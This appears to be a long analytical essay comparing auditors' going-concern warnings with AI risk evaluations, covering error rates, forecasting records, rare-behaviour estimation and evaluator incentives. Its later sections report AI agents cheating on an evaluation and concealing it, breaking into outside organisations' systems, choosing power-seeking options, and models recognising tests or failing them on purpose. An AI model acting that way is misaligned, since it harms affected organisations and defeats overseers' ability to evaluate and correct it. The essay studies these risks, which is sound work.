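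Some of the British failures should not have been hard to foresee. Brackley and colleagues found 39 companies whose last accounts showed both a loss and debts greater than their assets, and auditors had warned about only 20 of them. But 60% of the 250 companies had not reported a loss in their last accounts, so many of the other failures would have been harder to foresee. ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, replied that the research had neglected the role of company directors and the government's decision to halt audit reforms.

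The bank study has both the highest rate of missed failures and the lowest rate of false warnings. Its percentages and sample size imply that about 155 banks failed, and that auditors gave about 46 warnings, 16 of them about banks that failed. Roughly a third of the banks with warnings failed within a year, compared with less than 3% of the others. Auditors apparently gave a warning only when a bank's condition was very bad, perhaps because a warning could start a run. KPMG's decision not to give a warning about Silicon Valley Bank was therefore typical for a failing bank.

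### When auditors become more cautious

Auditors warn more often after a scandal or a change in the rules. Enron, a US energy company that had hidden large debts, collapsed in December 2001 after its auditor had passed its accounts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama reported in 2005 that auditors were more likely to have warned about companies that went bankrupt after Enron's collapse than about those that went bankrupt before it. Carson and colleagues found that auditors still missed many failures, and most of the period they covered came after the reforms.

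Auditors who issue more warnings may have lowered their threshold for warning rather than become better at recognising which companies will fail. If the auditors in the illustrative example warned another 100 companies, and five of those failed, they would miss 22 of the 60 failures (37% instead of 45%). But 282 of their 320 warnings would look wrong (88% instead of 85%). Hardies and colleagues call this change greater conservatism, and use "accuracy" only when missed failures fall without a rise in false warnings.

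Belgium's audit profession adopted a more detailed going-concern standard in 2000, with similar results. Auditors then missed fewer failures but gave more false warnings, according to research by Carcello, Vanstraelen and Willenborg that Hardies and colleagues cite. A legislator who looked only at bankrupt companies would have seen the improvement but not the additional false warnings.

General uncertainty can have an even larger effect. In 2020, during the pandemic, Dutch auditors gave 1,759 going-concern warnings, up from 504 in 2019, while the bankruptcies Bosman identified among audited organisations fell from 70 to 35. Unless bankruptcies rose enormously afterwards, nearly all the extra warnings will count as false, although auditors had good reason in 2020 to doubt the survival of many companies.

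### Large and small audit firms

The Big Four have generally done better than smaller firms in audits of listed companies. Hardies and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which found that the largest firms missed fewer failures and gave fewer false warnings. Gold and Pelja also found the Big Four more accurate over periods from one to three years.

This advantage does not appear everywhere. In the Belgian sample the Big Four missed 72% of the failures and other firms missed 65%, but the difference was no longer significant once Hardies and colleagues allowed for the clients' condition. Neither the experience of the partner in charge nor specialisation in the client's industry made a significant difference. Large firms may do better elsewhere because they have more to lose from a public failure or a lawsuit. That matters less in Belgium, where most companies are private and investors rarely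 sue auditors.

The British figures are hard to compare across audit firms. KPMG had issued going-concern warnings for 38% of its failed clients, Deloitte for 36%, PwC for 23% and EY for 20%, while firms outside the Big Four had done so for 17%. But EY's clients had looked healthier, with only 8% reporting both a loss and debts greater than their assets, compared with about 23% of KPMG's. EY may have been less willing to warn, or fewer of its clients may have been in visible trouble, and the warning rates alone are not enough to tell which.

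In the bank study, larger audit firms missed fewer failures but did not give significantly fewer false warnings. Firms that specialised in a particular state's banks did better on both counts. They may have known more about local borrowers and property markets, though the study measured only each firm's share of the state's bank auditing, not its staff's knowledge.

### Do auditors see more than public data shows?

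If access to board minutes, lenders' letters and managers helps auditors forecast, their opinions should identify some failures that an outsider with only the published accounts would miss.

Since the 1960s, researchers have been building statistical models that outsiders can use to predict bankruptcy. A typical model combines several ratios, such as profits to assets and debts to assets, into one measure of risk. Early comparisons suggested that these models predicted bankruptcy better than auditors did, but bankrupt companies often made up a far larger share of the samples than they do of companies in general.

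A model can look much better than it is when it is tested on a sample with a far larger share of failed companies than the real population. Suppose a model catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of survivors. In a sample of 50 failed and 50 surviving companies, it flags 45, of which 40 failed, so 89% of its flags are correct. Auditors always work with populations in which failures are rare. Among 10,000 companies of which 100 fail, the same model flags 80 failures and 990 survivors, so only 7.5% of its flags are correct.

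Hopwood, McKeown and Mutchler re-examined the question in 1994, allowing for realistic proportions of failing companies and separating companies under financial stress from the rest. With these changes, the models were no longer clearly better than the auditors, and neither predicted bankruptcy very well.

A more recent paper, *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* (Gutiérrez Caro, Krupa and colleagues, 2020), used data from 1996 to 2015. It found that the auditor's opinion alone predicted defaults about as well as a model based on financial ratios, though the two did not identify exactly the same companies. Adding the opinions to a model that already used ratios and stock market data increased the number of defaults it predicted by 4.4%.

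Auditors do seem to know something that public data does not show, but their opinions add only a little to what that data predicts, considering that they have spent weeks inside the company. This may be partly because the opinion is a yes or no. A model can give one company a 2% risk and another a 30% risk, while an auditor who warns about neither gives readers no way to tell them apart. Even an auditor whose private information is much better than the model's data might convey little of it this way.

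Outsiders also have information that auditors' opinions do not reflect. Condie and Moon examined posts about distressed US companies on Twitter and on Stocktwits, a similar site for investors. Their sample covered 15,184 annual audit opinions on 3,706 companies, dated from 2010 to 2018. They used a machine-learning model trained on language to rate how pessimistic each company's posts had been in the 90 days before the auditor's opinion. They counted a company as failed if it went bankrupt or was removed from a stock exchange for certain reasons, such as a share price that had fallen too low.

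Companies with more pessimistic posts were more likely to fail, even after Condie and Moon allowed for other signs of distress, such as how many investors were betting against the shares. The effect was modest, with a one-standard-deviation increase in pessimism raising the chance of failure by 0.06 percentage points, about 7% of the average rate. The link was stronger for small companies, which investors usually know less about.

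Pessimism in the posts was not significantly related to whether the auditor gave a warning, and taking the auditor's opinion into account hardly changed how well the posts predicted failure, so the two sources contained largely separate information. Pessimism also predicted credit downgrades and fewer new share issues, and Condie and Moon therefore suggest that the posts partly reflect how hard it will be for a company to raise money.

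Auditors did better on companies with more pessimistic posts. They missed 59% of the failures in the most pessimistic third of the sample, compared with 87% in the most optimistic third. Of the companies they warned about, 81% survived in the most pessimistic third, compared with 91% in the most optimistic. The difference in survival could arise simply because companies with pessimistic posts fail more often, as in the illustrative example, but a higher failure rate would not by itself reduce the share of failures that auditors missed. Some failing companies may just be easier for everyone to recognise.

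These comparisons show that access to a company's records is no substitute for knowing what its customers and investors are about to do. They do not show that an auditor could improve much by reading social media, because the posts covered only companies that people were discussing, and managers or short sellers might try to influence the posts if they knew auditors were paying attention.

### Is "error" the right word?

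Many accounting researchers dislike the word "error" for these results. Geiger and colleagues use it only because the rest of the literature does, and object that the standards never required a prediction. Hardies and colleagues prefer "misclassification". An auditor who gave no warning may have judged the evidence correctly before later events caused the company to fail. A warned company may also have survived because the warning prompted its managers or lenders to rescue it.

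Gold and Pelja add that bankruptcy is only one possible result of serious distress. A company can also renegotiate its debts, sell most of its business or find a buyer. Most of these studies count such a company as a survivor and its auditor's warning as false, even though shareholders may have lost nearly everything.

But the objection is a good defence of the false warnings (85% in the illustrative example) and a weaker one of the missed failures (45%). Brackley and colleagues also regard a going-concern opinion as a warning, not a prediction, and conclude that auditors should give it readily. They think a false warning does little harm, but that nearly every company that fails should have received a warning, unless its directors hid important information or something unexpected happened.

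Warned companies also fail less often than auditors' stated threshold implies. The auditors whom Daugherty and colleagues surveyed said, on average, that substantial doubt begins at a 67% chance of failure. If auditors warned only above that level and judged the chances correctly, more than two-thirds of warned companies would fail. In the US studies, about 5% to 20% did. Some of the gap must come from the studies' narrow definition of failure, because auditors may have in mind a company that cannot pay its debts on time, which happens more often than bankruptcy. The rest suggests that auditors either overestimate the danger or warn at a much lower probability than they state.

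The rates over hundreds of bankruptcies measure how much a reader can rely on auditors' opinions, whatever the auditors intended. Auditors gave no warning before 40% of US bankruptcies, so an investor should not treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, even if every one of those auditors followed the standard.

### Beyond twelve months

Auditors' warnings also predict some bankruptcies that happen after the year the warnings are supposed to cover. Gold and Pelja compared warned and unwarned companies over successive periods, allowing for size, stock exchange listing, a standard measure of financial health and several other differences. The table shows their results converted to odds ratios. An odds ratio of 3 means a warned company's odds of bankruptcy were three times those of a similar unwarned company.

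| Time since the audit report | Odds ratio for a warned company |
|---|---|
| 0–12 months | about 24 |
| 12–24 months | about 3.1 |
| 24–36 months | about 1.4 |

The second and third rows leave out companies that had already gone bankrupt, so every warning in them looked false at the end of the first year. Many of those warnings were more early than wrong. Of the warned companies that filed for bankruptcy during the study, half took longer than 29 months.

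An old warning remains useful even after the auditor withdraws it. If a company had a warning one year and none the next, its odds of bankruptcy in the following 12 months were still about three times those of a company with no warning in either year. Only about 1.5% of the bankruptcies involved companies in this position, so the estimate is less certain than the others.

The reason an auditor gave for a warning also helped predict bankruptcy. Gold and Pelja's figures imply that about 15% of warnings that mentioned a default on debt preceded a bankruptcy within a year, compared with about 4% of those that mentioned losses and 2% of those that mentioned problems with the business model. They had expected cash shortages to matter mainly in the short term and weak business models to matter later, but cash shortages still predicted bankruptcy in the third year, perhaps because they often reflect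 a business that cannot make money.

None of this proves that auditors can predict failures two or three years ahead. A company in serious trouble often stays in trouble, so an opinion about the next 12 months will predict later failures even if the auditor never thought about them. Gold and Pelja acknowledge that their results support regulators either extending the 12-month period or leaving it alone, because auditors' judgments are already informative beyond it.

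Auditors would also have less information to support forecasts that look further ahead. The law firm RPC's note *Auditors face liability risk in longer going concern reviews* reports ICAEW's concern that longer forecasts are more uncertain and require auditors to rely more on their own judgment. Requests for such forecasts could also widen auditors' legal duties to third parties.

Since 2014, Britain's corporate governance code has required the directors of certain large listed companies to publish a longer forecast, called a viability statement. They must choose a period significantly longer than 12 months, explain the choice, and state whether they reasonably expect the company to keep operating and pay its debts throughout. The regulator introduced the statement after the financial crisis, because directors had tended to admit serious doubts only when a company was close to collapse.

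In *The Effectiveness of the UK's Viability Statement in Providing Early Warning Signs*, Wang, Alam and colleagues examined viability statements for 2015 to 2021. Directors confirmed that the company was viable in all but 1.5% of cases. A missing confirmation was a sign of greater distress over each of the next five years, with the strongest statistical evidence for the fifth. Auditors' warnings were most informative about the first two years.

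The two kinds of warning often concerned different companies. When directors did not confirm viability, the auditor had given no going-concern warning in 48% of cases, and the directors' own statement about the next 12 months contained no warning in 64%. These positions can be consistent, since a company may have enough money for one year but not for three. Harrow Pumps would be in this situation if its loan fell due in month sixteen.

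This evidence is weaker than the American evidence on bankruptcies. Too few large British companies fail for a comparison with actual failures, so Wang and colleagues used the expected default frequency, a statistical estimate of how likely a company is to default. Their study therefore shows that a missing confirmation predicted a higher estimated risk of default later, but not that it predicted failure. Only about 30 confirmations were missing, including cases where the company had published no viability statement. When the researchers used a different scale for the risk, the first-year result was no longer significant, but the results for years two to five were significant.

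The requirement may also have changed how auditors behave. After it took effect, auditors became more likely to give going-concern warnings to distressed British companies than to similar companies in the European Union. Wang and colleagues think directors had to examine their companies' prospects more thoroughly, which gave auditors better evidence. Without figures on which of the warned companies failed, it is hard to know whether auditors became more accurate or only more cautious.

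Directors of the great majority of companies confirmed viability, most of them over a three-year period. Companies that chose longer periods tended to have a lower risk of later distress. The written explanations were less reliable. Those that were longer and harder to read, with fewer negative words, tended to come from companies at higher risk. Wang and colleagues suspect that some managers used the text to make a weak company look stronger.

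## Scoring verdicts about rare catastrophes

Researchers could score going-concern opinions because hundreds of companies fail every year. Gold and Pelja alone had 762 US bankruptcies to match with audit reports. Nobody has an AI catastrophe to match with an evaluator's verdict, so the share of catastrophes that evaluators missed is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A researcher could calculate a rate of false warnings, but every warning so far would count as false, however skilled the evaluator.

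### What a quiet record rules out

A series of "low risk" verdicts with no catastrophe is still some evidence. Suppose that evaluators issue n such verdicts, that each model has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in the period its verdict covers, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, a quiet record rules out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest risk it leaves open is

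p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| "Low risk" verdicts, no catastrophe | Highest risk per verdict still open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

METR has produced fifteen evaluation reports in three and a half years. At that pace, 300 verdicts would take about 70 years. Even then, the record would be compatible with a 1% risk per verdict, or an average of three catastrophes in 300 verdicts.

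Twelve quiet outcomes also do little to distinguish a good evaluator from a poor one. If one evaluator's "low risk" models really carry a 0.1% risk and another's carry a 5% risk, the first evaluator has a 99% chance of twelve quiet outcomes and the second has a 54% chance. A reader who began by thinking either evaluator equally likely to have written the verdicts would be only about 65% sure that it was the first.

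Asking evaluators for exact probabilities would not solve this. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. If no catastrophe happens, an evaluator who said 5% scores 0.0025 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. An evaluator who always says 0% keeps a perfect score of 0 until the first catastrophe.

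The figures in the table are also too optimistic, because successive AI models violate both assumptions. A developer usually builds a new model with many of the same methods and safeguards as the last one, and the evaluator judges it with similar tests. If the models all share a flaw that nobody has noticed, the verdicts are right or wrong together. Twelve verdicts that carry only as much information as four independent ones leave open a risk of up to 53%, and this limit rises to 95% if they carry only as much as one.

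The risk is also unlikely to be equal across models, since later models are more capable. If it doubled with every model, twelve models without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a risk of up to about 86% from the newest, because most of the earlier ones would have been too weak to do much harm. Better safeguards could lower the risk instead, but we can't tell from the absence of catastrophes whether it has risen or fallen. A verdict may also have prompted the developer to remove the danger.

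### The record of AI forecasters

An evaluator's argument usually includes claims that people can check sooner, such as how capable models will become. METR made such a projection for OpenAI's models, and it held on the available measurements. A single projection gives little evidence about forecasting skill, but other forecasters have longer records.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd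 joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

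Experts made their largest error in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

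The timing of Todd's comparison exaggerates the pattern somewhat. In October, a forecast for December can already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. But the timing cannot explain a gap as large as 32% against 94%. The errors are also less independent than they look, since Todd traces many of them to a single question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue.

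Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. For a risk evaluator, this error matters more than the accurate mathematics forecast, because hacking ability can contribute directly to a catastrophe.

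People who expect too little progress would also underestimate risk if their verdict depends on models being unable to do something. Suppose an evaluator expects a dangerous ability to arrive in 18 months, but progress is 50% faster than expected and it arrives in 12. A verdict about the next 15 months would be wrong, though one about the next six months would be unaffected.

Test results can add to the same error. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that an evaluation shows the least a model can do but not the most. They cite a security test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. An evaluator who relied on the first result would have based the forecast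 on far too low an estimate of the model's ability.

But a catastrophe also requires that somebody, or the model itself, uses the ability to do harm and that the safeguards fail. Forecasters may misjudge these further steps in the opposite direction. According to Todd, most of them did not expect large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Someone could therefore have underestimated how quickly models would improve and still have been right that the world would change slowly, or even have expected too much change. The forecasting record supports adding a margin for faster progress, but not multiplying every estimate of catastrophic risk by the same factor.

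### Smaller incidents as outcomes

Evaluators can also forecast lesser incidents that might precede a catastrophe, and many occurred in 2026. In the best-known case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) summarizes Chris Painter's Senate testimony about the break-in. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 eventually took part in the break-in. He added that the agents had found ways to cheat on the evaluation and then spent days trying to conceal it.

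METR had published its assessment of agents inside four leading companies two months earlier. It reported that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have done so. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July incident fits METR's description well, since the agents were trying to get away with cheating. METR had also predicted that more robust rogue deployments would soon become more plausible, and several hundred agents working together for days is at least a step in that direction.

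The incident is only a partial test of the verdict. METR had assessed agents that companies use internally, while OpenAI had started the July agents for an evaluation. METR had also thought the agents it studied could not survive a company's determined effort to find and stop them, which is harder than hiding something for several days.

The wording of the verdict limits the test further, because "plausibly" fits whether or not an incident occurs. If METR had forecast a 40% chance that agents at one of the four companies would break into an outside organisation's systems before October, the July incident would have given that forecast a Brier score of 0.36. A 90% forecast would have scored 0.01. With a few dozen such forecasts, researchers could begin to measure how well evaluators judge agents' behaviour.

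People scoring these verdicts would first have to agree on what to count. METR's May report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By late September the reported figure was at least tens of thousands, most of them not known to have caused real harm, according to an Axios report cited in Marcus (2026), *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*. The two counts cover different material, and companies looked much harder for incidents after July, so the increase does not mean that agents became a thousand times worse in four months. Bankruptcy researchers can take their outcomes from court files, but a developer may know of an incident that it never makes public, a concern that Senator Andy Kim raised at the hearing.

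A count of incidents is more useful alongside the number of opportunities for one to occur. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases of access to outside organisations' systems, CFO Dive reported. That is about one organisation for every 47,000 runs. With only three cases, the true rate could reasonably be between one in 16,000 and one in 230,000. In August, Anthropic found another case, from a January test, so its July disclosure of three cases was incomplete.

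To estimate the rate of catastrophes, an evaluator needs both a reliable incident rate and the share of incidents that would become catastrophes. If 20,000 incidents have led to no catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on that share is about 0.015%, assuming that each incident has the same independent chance. At that limit, another 20,000 incidents under the same conditions would lead to an average of three catastrophes, with a 95% chance of at least one. The real share may be far lower, but counting harmless incidents cannot establish that.

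Investigating individual incidents may reveal more than counting them. An attack that stopped only because the agents had reached their goal is a worse sign than one that a safeguard blocked. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), OpenAI published a technical report on the July incident in late August, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, released their own analyses.

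A catastrophe might also happen without smaller incidents first. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" at the hearing, but a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. Barnett and Thiergart made a similar objection to developers' practice of watching for precursor abilities, weaker skills that should appear before dangerous ones. They argued that the dangerous skills may follow the weaker ones in less than the time between evaluations, or that one technical advance may produce both at once. The events of 2026 show that at least some kinds of loss of control appear first in a mild form, but they aren't evidence about an engineered pandemic, which might have no milder version that anybody notices.

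### Predicting rare behaviour from a small test

Some failures are too rare to show up in an ordinary test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for estimating them before they happen. The method measures how close each question comes to producing a dangerous answer, instead of recording only whether it does.

For each question, they estimated the probability p that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour. They could do this by asking the same question many times or, with less computation, by reading off the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but a few were much larger, and much of the danger in a large deployment comes from those few.

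Jones and colleagues then examined how the largest probability grows with the number of questions. They converted each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of each score's rarity. Extending the line gives an estimate of the largest p among many more questions. The line implies that −ln p for the most dangerous question shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in questions.

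As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous question in 100 has a p of 0.01% and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 0.1%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in questions, it reaches 3.89 at 100,000 questions, which corresponds to a p of about 2%. An evaluator could thus predict, from a test of 1,000 questions in which nothing went wrong, that somebody will find a question that works about one time in 50.

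The same probabilities give the chance of at least one harmful answer when users ask each question once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even when no single question is likely to work.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 questions about each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 questions to estimate the risk from the most dangerous question among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. Estimates that are too low give false reassurance. The method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

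They also tested whether a business's instructions to a model, such as to act as a health assistant, could lead it to choose options that increased its own power, kept it running or moved its data elsewhere. The forecasts were again better than the simpler model's on most measures, but the model being tested only answered multiple-choice questions and might act differently with real tools.

A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is much more useful than knowing only that a risk is below 22%, though many fields would not accept so large an error. Evaluators can also check these forecasts against large numbers of outcomes, which they cannot do with a verdict about catastrophe. However, Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than a thousand times as many questions as they tested, and a popular model answers billions a day. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the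 same source, but real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

OpenAI has addressed part of that problem by testing with real conversations, a method it announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Researchers take conversations that users had with earlier models, remove identifying details, and let the new model write the next reply. They then check the replies for misbehaviour and estimate how often it will occur after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) calls the estimate "a checkable forecast", because the developer can later compare it with what users encountered.

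In a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation also estimated the new frequency more accurately than the difficult prompts did in all four reported comparisons, and more accurately than assuming no change from the previous model in eight of eleven. Eight or more wins out of eleven would happen by luck about 11% of the time, so the advantage over assuming no change is uncertain. The blog post *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that the results were more mixed when OpenAI included all kinds of misbehaviour.

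The arithmetic that limits the verdicts also limits the simulation when the behaviour is very rare. If a million simulated replies contain no misbehaviour, the true frequency could still be as high as about three in a million, or about 3,000 cases in a billion real replies.

Agents that use tools are the hardest to simulate, because researchers have to reconstruct the files, networks and earlier results that each next step depends on. The agents in the July incident used tools, acted over several days and influenced one another. A method that predicts single replies well could miss such behaviour completely.

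Outside evaluators also usually lack access to user conversations, which are private and which developers usually cannot share. OpenAI has tried public collections of chats as a substitute. These may be a useful starting point, but they do not represent everything people do with a model. Outside evaluators therefore have the least suitable data for independently checking a developer's forecast, even though they most need such a check. They could still ask the developer to publish the forecast before release and the observed frequency afterwards. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue for monitoring systems throughout their use, partly because users and their surroundings keep changing after any test.

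### When the model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model might misbehave once in 1,000 uses but never when it recognises a test. In 10,000 trials that it mistook for real use, an evaluator would expect about ten cases of misbehaviour. If it recognised 99% of the trials, only the other 100 could reveal any misbehaviour, and the evaluator would have a 90% chance of seeing none. Running more tests of the same kind would help very little.

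Simulated conversations seem to reduce this problem. According to the blog post on OpenAI's method, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and nearly 100% of traditional tests such as SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems. If a model recognised about 5% of trials as tests, almost all the trials in the example would still be informative.

The similar averages are encouraging but not conclusive. A model might fail to recognise that ordinary conversations are simulated but still recognise the few simulations in which it could do serious harm. Researchers also infer a model's awareness partly from its written reasoning. Liu reports that Hobbhahn told the Senate that in 2025 people already could not fully understand one OpenAI model's reasoning, and that researchers had no reliable solution.

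A model could also hide an ability by failing a test on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart discuss training a model on examples of a task to reveal what it can do. They think this might work for known types of software flaws, but not for skills that no person has, because nobody could supply the examples. Evaluators can instead set up a situation in which the model seems able to cause harm unobserved. Harm in that situation would be important evidence, but a model that behaves well may have recognized the test. Barnett and Thiergart are arguing about what tests can establish in principle, and they do not measure how often models deceive evaluators.

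Awareness of a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. When Anthropic's models entered outside organisations' systems in 2026, they had been told they were working in a simulation. A model might attack a target it believes is artificial but refuse to attack one it believes is real. An evaluator who wants to predict behaviour in use therefore needs to know what the model believed about its situation, whether it passed or failed.

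## Why unfavourable verdicts are held back

An auditor who expects a company to fail can have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. The company may hire another firm, stop buying other services from the auditor, or collapse because of the warning. But if the auditor gives no warning, investors who lose money may sue. AI evaluators have less to fear from lawsuits, and many take no payment, but developers control what evaluators can examine and often have a say in what evaluators publish.

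A simple model shows how such costs could affect a decision. Let p be the chance of failure, C the cost to the auditor of warning a company that survives, and L the cost of staying silent about a company that fails. If correct opinions cost the auditor nothing, it does best to warn when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or in other words when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that a false warning costs an auditor $1 million in lost business, and a missed failure costs $4 million in lawsuits and damage to the firm's reputation. The auditor should then warn whenever the chance of failure is above 20%, so it should warn about Harrow Pumps, whose chance is 30%. If lawsuits became harder to win and the cost of a missed failure fell to $1 million, the threshold would rise to 50% and the auditor would no longer warn about Harrow Pumps.

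Auditing standards don't allow auditors to weigh their own costs in this way, and few auditors would admit to it. Researchers therefore check whether warnings become more or less common when those costs change.

### Losing the client

Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008), in *Costs Associated with Going-Concern-Modified Audit Opinions*, compared Australian companies that had received their first going-concern opinion with other distressed companies that had not. The companies that received the opinion were more likely to change auditors afterwards. The comparison with other distressed companies matters because distress alone can lead to a switch, as when a company looks for a cheaper firm or an auditor resigns to avoid a risky client. Even so, a company may be in worse condition than its accounts show, which could lead to both the opinion and the switch.

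Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, pointed out that testing whether companies get better reports by switching auditors requires comparing the new auditor's report with the one the old auditor would have given in the same year. Some researchers had relied on the wrong comparison, concluding that opinion shopping did not work because early studies found that companies often got another unfavourable report after switching.

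Suppose a distressed company has a 60% chance of a warning if it keeps its auditor and a 50% chance if it switches, while a typical healthy company has a 2% chance and no reason to switch. Switching cuts a distressed company's risk by ten percentage points. But half of the distressed companies that switch will still get a warning, so a researcher who compares them with the mostly healthy companies that stayed will think switching did not help.

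Nobody can observe the report that a company would have received from an auditor it did not use, so Lennox estimated it. Using data on listed British companies, he modelled how the chance of an unfavourable report depended on a company's finances, its previous report and whether it had just changed auditors. He then calculated each company's chance if it kept its auditor and if it switched. He found that the companies would have received more unfavourable reports if they had all made the opposite choice, which suggests that opinion shopping worked. Chung, Sonu, Zang and colleagues also found signs that it worked when they applied a similar method to US going-concern opinions in *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion and Subsequent Audit Quality* (2019).

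These results depend on how well the statistical models predict reports that no auditor wrote. But unlike counting switches, the method also covers companies that kept a lenient auditor. If managers threaten to leave and the auditor gives in, no switch takes place, so a study of switching alone would miss the most effective kind of opinion shopping.

### Fees

In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between going-concern opinions and the fees companies paid their auditors, whether for the audit, for other services or in total. They studied more than a thousand financially distressed US companies, soon after new rules had forced companies to disclose these fees. Many people suspect that auditors go easy on clients who pay them well, especially those who also buy tax advice or consulting, but DeFond and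 his colleagues suggested that auditors have more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing one client.

Reynolds and Francis (2000) reached a similar conclusion in *Does size matter?*, which examined how much each client contributed to its local audit office's income. Offices of the largest US audit firms did not treat their most important clients more favourably. If anything, they were more likely to warn about them, perhaps because a large client's failure does an office more damage.

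British evidence is less reassuring. Basioudis, Papakonstantinou and Geiger (2008), in *Audit Fees, Non-Audit Fees and Auditor Going-Concern Reporting Decisions in the United Kingdom*, found that distressed companies were less likely to receive a going-concern warning if they paid their auditor high fees for non-audit services, and more likely to receive one if they paid high audit fees. The second result probably has an innocent explanation, since an auditor does more work on a company that might fail and charges for it. The effect of fees on opinions is therefore hard to study, because the company's condition affects both.

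An auditor who wants to keep a client should care most about future fees. *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence* (Blay and Geiger, 2013) found that distressed US companies that received no going-concern warning tended to pay their auditors more in the following year. Auditors may have withheld warnings to keep valuable clients, or they may have correctly recognised which companies would recover and so be able to afford larger fees.

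In these studies, the evidence that companies choose among auditors is stronger than the evidence that large fees change an auditor's decisions, at least in the US, where auditors have unusually strong reasons to fear lawsuits. The studies do not support the simple claim that auditors sell their opinions.

### Lawsuits and needless warnings

When a bankrupt company cannot repay its investors, they often look for someone else who can. A going-concern opinion gives the auditor a good defence, because the investors had been warned. Carcello and Palmrose (1994) found in *Auditor Litigation and Modified Reporting on Bankrupt Clients* that auditors who had given a warning before a bankruptcy fared better in litigation than those who had not.

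This comparison probably understates the protection. Auditors are more likely to warn about companies whose investors are likely to sue, so warned companies start with a higher risk of a lawsuit. To account for this, Kaplan and Williams (2013) estimated the effects of lawsuit risk and warnings on each other in *Do Going Concern Audit Reports Protect Auditors from Litigation?* They found that auditors gave more warnings when they had more reason to expect a lawsuit, and that the warnings reduced the risk of one.

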